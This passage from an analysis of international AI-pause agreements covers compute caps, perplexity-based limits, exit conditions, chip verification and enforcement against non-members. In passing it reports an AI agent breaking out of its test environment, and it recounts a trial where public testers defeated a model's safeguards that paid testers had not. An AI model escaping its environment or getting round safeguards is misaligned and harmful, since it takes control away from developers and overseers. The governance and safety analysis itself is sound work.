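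The consensus rule has kept the seed and geoengineering moratoria in place because nobody could get the agreement needed to lift them. The same rule would weaken a compute cap, which becomes less effective every year that the parties fail to agree on a lower one. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Review conferences every three years would be too slow on their own, because an unchanged cap would allow 27 times as much effective training by the first one.

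One remedy would be to write automatic reductions into the text, lowering the cap by a factor of three each year unless the parties agreed to slow them. The cap would reach the draft's 10^22 line after a little over four years, and the parties would then have to decide whether to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a way to decide how far to lower the compute cap. Most of them are independent researchers, and one is from the campaign group PauseAI. Under their proposal, an expert panel would regularly revise the cap using a broad set of ability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, the panel would lower the cap to match. The limit would apply to compute rather than test scores because tests can find only the dangers their designers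 thought of. The researchers acknowledge that testing is still imprecise, so the cap would need a wide safety margin. The European Commission already has a similar power, since it can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, instead of by the compute they put in. The model reads a passage one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token, log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole passage. A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.69 means that the uncertainty in the model's predictions was,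 on average, about the same as in a guess between two equally likely options.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage from the essay quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not pass one until they had met a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring their models.

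Altman and Brockman took up the measure on 30 November, when they called for agreed limits. Constantin reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and gave OpenAI as an example. When an agent broke out of its test environment in September, the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost". But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

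The score would also need a much tighter definition to work as a limit. Davidmanheim points out on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with −ln *p* values that add up to 900 for each. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, they score 0.69 and 0.50. If the minimum allowed score were 0.68, only the second developer would break the limit, even though the models are equally capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

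*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores measure how well the models predict code they had not seen in training. An international limit would need a wider range of text, and somebody would have to keep that text secret, because a model that has trained on the test passages will predict them very well.

A perplexity limit would also miss the effects of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes, because this happens after the stage that OpenAI's scores measure. A developer that reached the limit could use all its remaining compute for reinforcement learning and produce a much more capable model with the same official score.

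A perplexity limit would still have one advantage over a compute limit. It would not loosen 243-fold in five years, because a more efficient training method would bring a developer to the limit sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute alone because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also track perplexity as it falls during training and stop before they cross the limit.

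A compute cap and a perplexity limit have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. The draft's separate cap on further training would limit how far a developer could go with reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would catch gains from better training methods that a compute cap misses. An outsider can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, but a perplexity limit would require developers to let an inspector test their unfinished models.

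### Research that may continue

The draft tests AI training by its size, which is a better test than the 2010 paragraph's "controlled setting" because AI training takes place indoors anyway. Anyone may run experiments that use fewer than 10^22 operations, and the government does not have to judge whether the work is genuine science.

The London Protocol's members tried to define genuine science for ocean fertilization, but their test would work badly for AI. It requires scientists to commit to publishing their results and to forgo direct financial gain. Companies do most large-scale AI research and expect to profit from it. Publishing would be harmful if the research found a cheaper way to train a powerful model, and the draft forbids publishing research of that kind.

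Restricting research has drawbacks that the moratoria did not have. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea", but would have each government impose penalties and offer a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. They cite the US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, though American courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. Algorithms are much harder to separate by purpose than bomb designs. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train a medical model may well have found a cheaper way to train any model, and the draft leaves officials to decide where to draw the line.

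### Who says that the pause is over

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how such an agreement should end. It reviews eight cases, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, germ weapons and the climate, and finds that none stated what conditions would show that the restraint had done its job and could end. Most only set rules for countries that wanted to leave. The two Convention texts are unusual in stating such a condition at all, though they do not say who would judge whether it has been met.

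Finke compares possible conditions for ending a pause by how well they track the real danger, how clearly the parties could tell that they had been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. These criteria conflict. Everybody can tell when a fixed period has ended, but its end doesn't show that AI is safe. A year without AI accidents is also easy to check, but somebody who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident, and a lack of accidents under the restrictions is poor evidence of what would happen without them.

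Progress in safety research is the exit condition most closely tied to the danger, but it is harder to judge. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an exit condition had relied on the paid trial, the parties would have lifted the pause even though the safeguard could be defeated.

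Finke therefore recommends that the parties put the limits in place first and settle the exit condition later. The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

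This names a body to work on the question, but Finke's agreement ends if the parties disagree, whereas the seed and geoengineering moratoria continue. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests that it might be enough for some of the parties to agree to move to the next phase, but this would help only if the countries with the leading developers accepted being outvoted.

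Scher and colleagues choose an unlimited term. They would lift the restrictions once safety researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, controls on misuse were strong, and a single internationally monitored project had taken over development. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. These terms would make the agreement hard to leave, but they might also make governments refuse to join. An initial five-year term that continues unless the parties agree to end it would be a compromise.

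### Finding the chips and checking their work

The Convention relied on voluntary reports, and five governments out of more than 190 sent one. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations of chips because each great power would assume that the other was hiding some. They combine several methods instead:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Data centres with about 10,000 chips or more | Smaller sites; what the chips are doing |
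| Sales records and monitoring of chip factories | Most past purchases and new chips | Smuggled chips |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether they are running | Sites that nobody has declared or suspected |
| Measurements of power, heat and data traffic | Signs of training at a declared site | Training methods that need little traffic between chips |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | False descriptions of that work | Work on undeclared chips |
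| Controls built into the chips | Location or use, without a visit | Older chips without the controls; tampering by a capable state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams |

With the methods of 2025, training needs far more traffic between chips than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore connect chips with slow cables, so that a data centre could serve customers but not train a large model. The draft bans research into training over slow connections partly because that research could defeat this limit.

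Big sites are the easiest to find but can break the 10^24 cap fastest. A developer could pass it in under three hours with 100,000 H100s, in 12 days with 1,000, and in nearly four months with 100. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A secret group of 1,000 is therefore the hard case, because it could break the cap within two weeks and is small enough to miss from the air. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

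The draft's commentary allows inspectors to start with the largest sites and work down. Under the suggested schedule, groups of 1,000 chips would be registered by day 10 and groups of 100 by day 100, shortly before each could have finished a banned run. Chips that inspectors could monitor remotely would make this much easier, but Scher and colleagues expect the necessary security to take two to five more years to develop.

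If one member suspects another of hiding a site, it can ask for a surprise inspection within 24 hours. The Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so as the draft is worded, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or on force. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it.

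Researchers are harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview them, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. These measures might reveal a large secret laboratory, but probably not three people working on a new method with ordinary computers.

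### Countries that stay out

Under the draft, only members may buy AI chips freely or run large groups of them. That gives countries a reason to join, which neither Convention text did. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, could take part without a formal seat. It is outside the main nuclear treaty but accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar one for AI.

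If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the draft provides for sanctions, then cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members would promise not to retaliate against each other for these measures. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that states do such things, but they are poor models for an agreement, because many lawyers consider strikes against a distant threat illegal and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Threatening to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be much more dangerous, and governments might not believe the threat.

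No wording solves the problem if the United States or China stays out. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps two years.

### An approval gate or a rule on activities

The seed moratorium works through regulators, whose approval companies need, whereas the geoengineering moratorium covers activities that somebody has to notice before anyone can stop them.

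A gate suits AI only if it comes before training. The American system of testing models before release would not stop a model from breaking out of a test environment during development. The draft has a gate for its middle band, where inspectors approve each run in advance, and a rule for activities above 10^24. Registering chips gives officials a way to detect violations of that rule.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would put controls earlier in the supply chain as well. Sellers would check who was buying chips, governments would limit how many factories could produce them, and the chips could stop after a set number of operations or work only with a valid licence. They liken this to payroll tax, which employers withhold before anyone can underpay. Audits would catch anyone who evaded these controls. They acknowledge that the hardware changes are not ready to use.

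Gates also give power to whoever controls them. A group of Indian hospitals that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body could create a presumption of approval for medical models, but either power could veto it. Poorer countries, which insisted at the UN Environment Assembly on keeping a say over solar geoengineering, would have good reason to object to this arrangement. Allowing appeals to a panel of other members and publishing the reasons for each refusal would partly answer the objection.

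### Starting with a soft text

The main argument for starting with a non-binding text is speed. Both moratoria took effect on the day the parties adopted them, while the London Protocol's binding amendment has 9 of the 37 acceptances it needs after more than a decade. A soft text can also lead to binding limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed governments to study the ozone layer but required no cuts in the chemicals that deplete it, and the Montreal Protocol required cuts two years later. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for the early stages of their plan, saying that arms control has often begun with exchanges of information and that governments could act now.

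Countries also leave binding treaties. The United States withdrew from its missile-defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Legal force doesn't make governments report, either. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted plans due that February.

Finke argues that AI needs limits from the start because it improves exponentially. The ozone layer was thinning slowly and at a fairly steady rate, so governments had time to study it first. If AI efficiency triples each year, two years of talks under a soft text would make any given cap nine times as generous. More chips would also spread in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues admit that a gradual start gives governments more opportunity to hide them.

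A soft cap would also tempt companies to ignore it in a way that the moratoria did not. A firm that obeyed while its rivals did not would lose customers within months, and the obvious response would be to stop obeying. The Convention's texts offer no evidence about how well a non-binding rule works under that kind of pressure.

The evidence favours a non-binding text for only some parts of an agreement. Governments could agree without a treaty to register large data centres, warn one another of big training runs and settle how to measure perplexity. None of these steps would make a company lose its lead, and satellites and sales records would expose the larger false declarations. The cap itself needs a binding treaty and inspectors. But governments need not wait until they can verify everything. The nuclear test ban of 1963 was binding but left out underground explosions, which were hard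 to detect at the time. An AI treaty could likewise begin with the data centres that governments can already find, and extend to smaller ones as detection improves.
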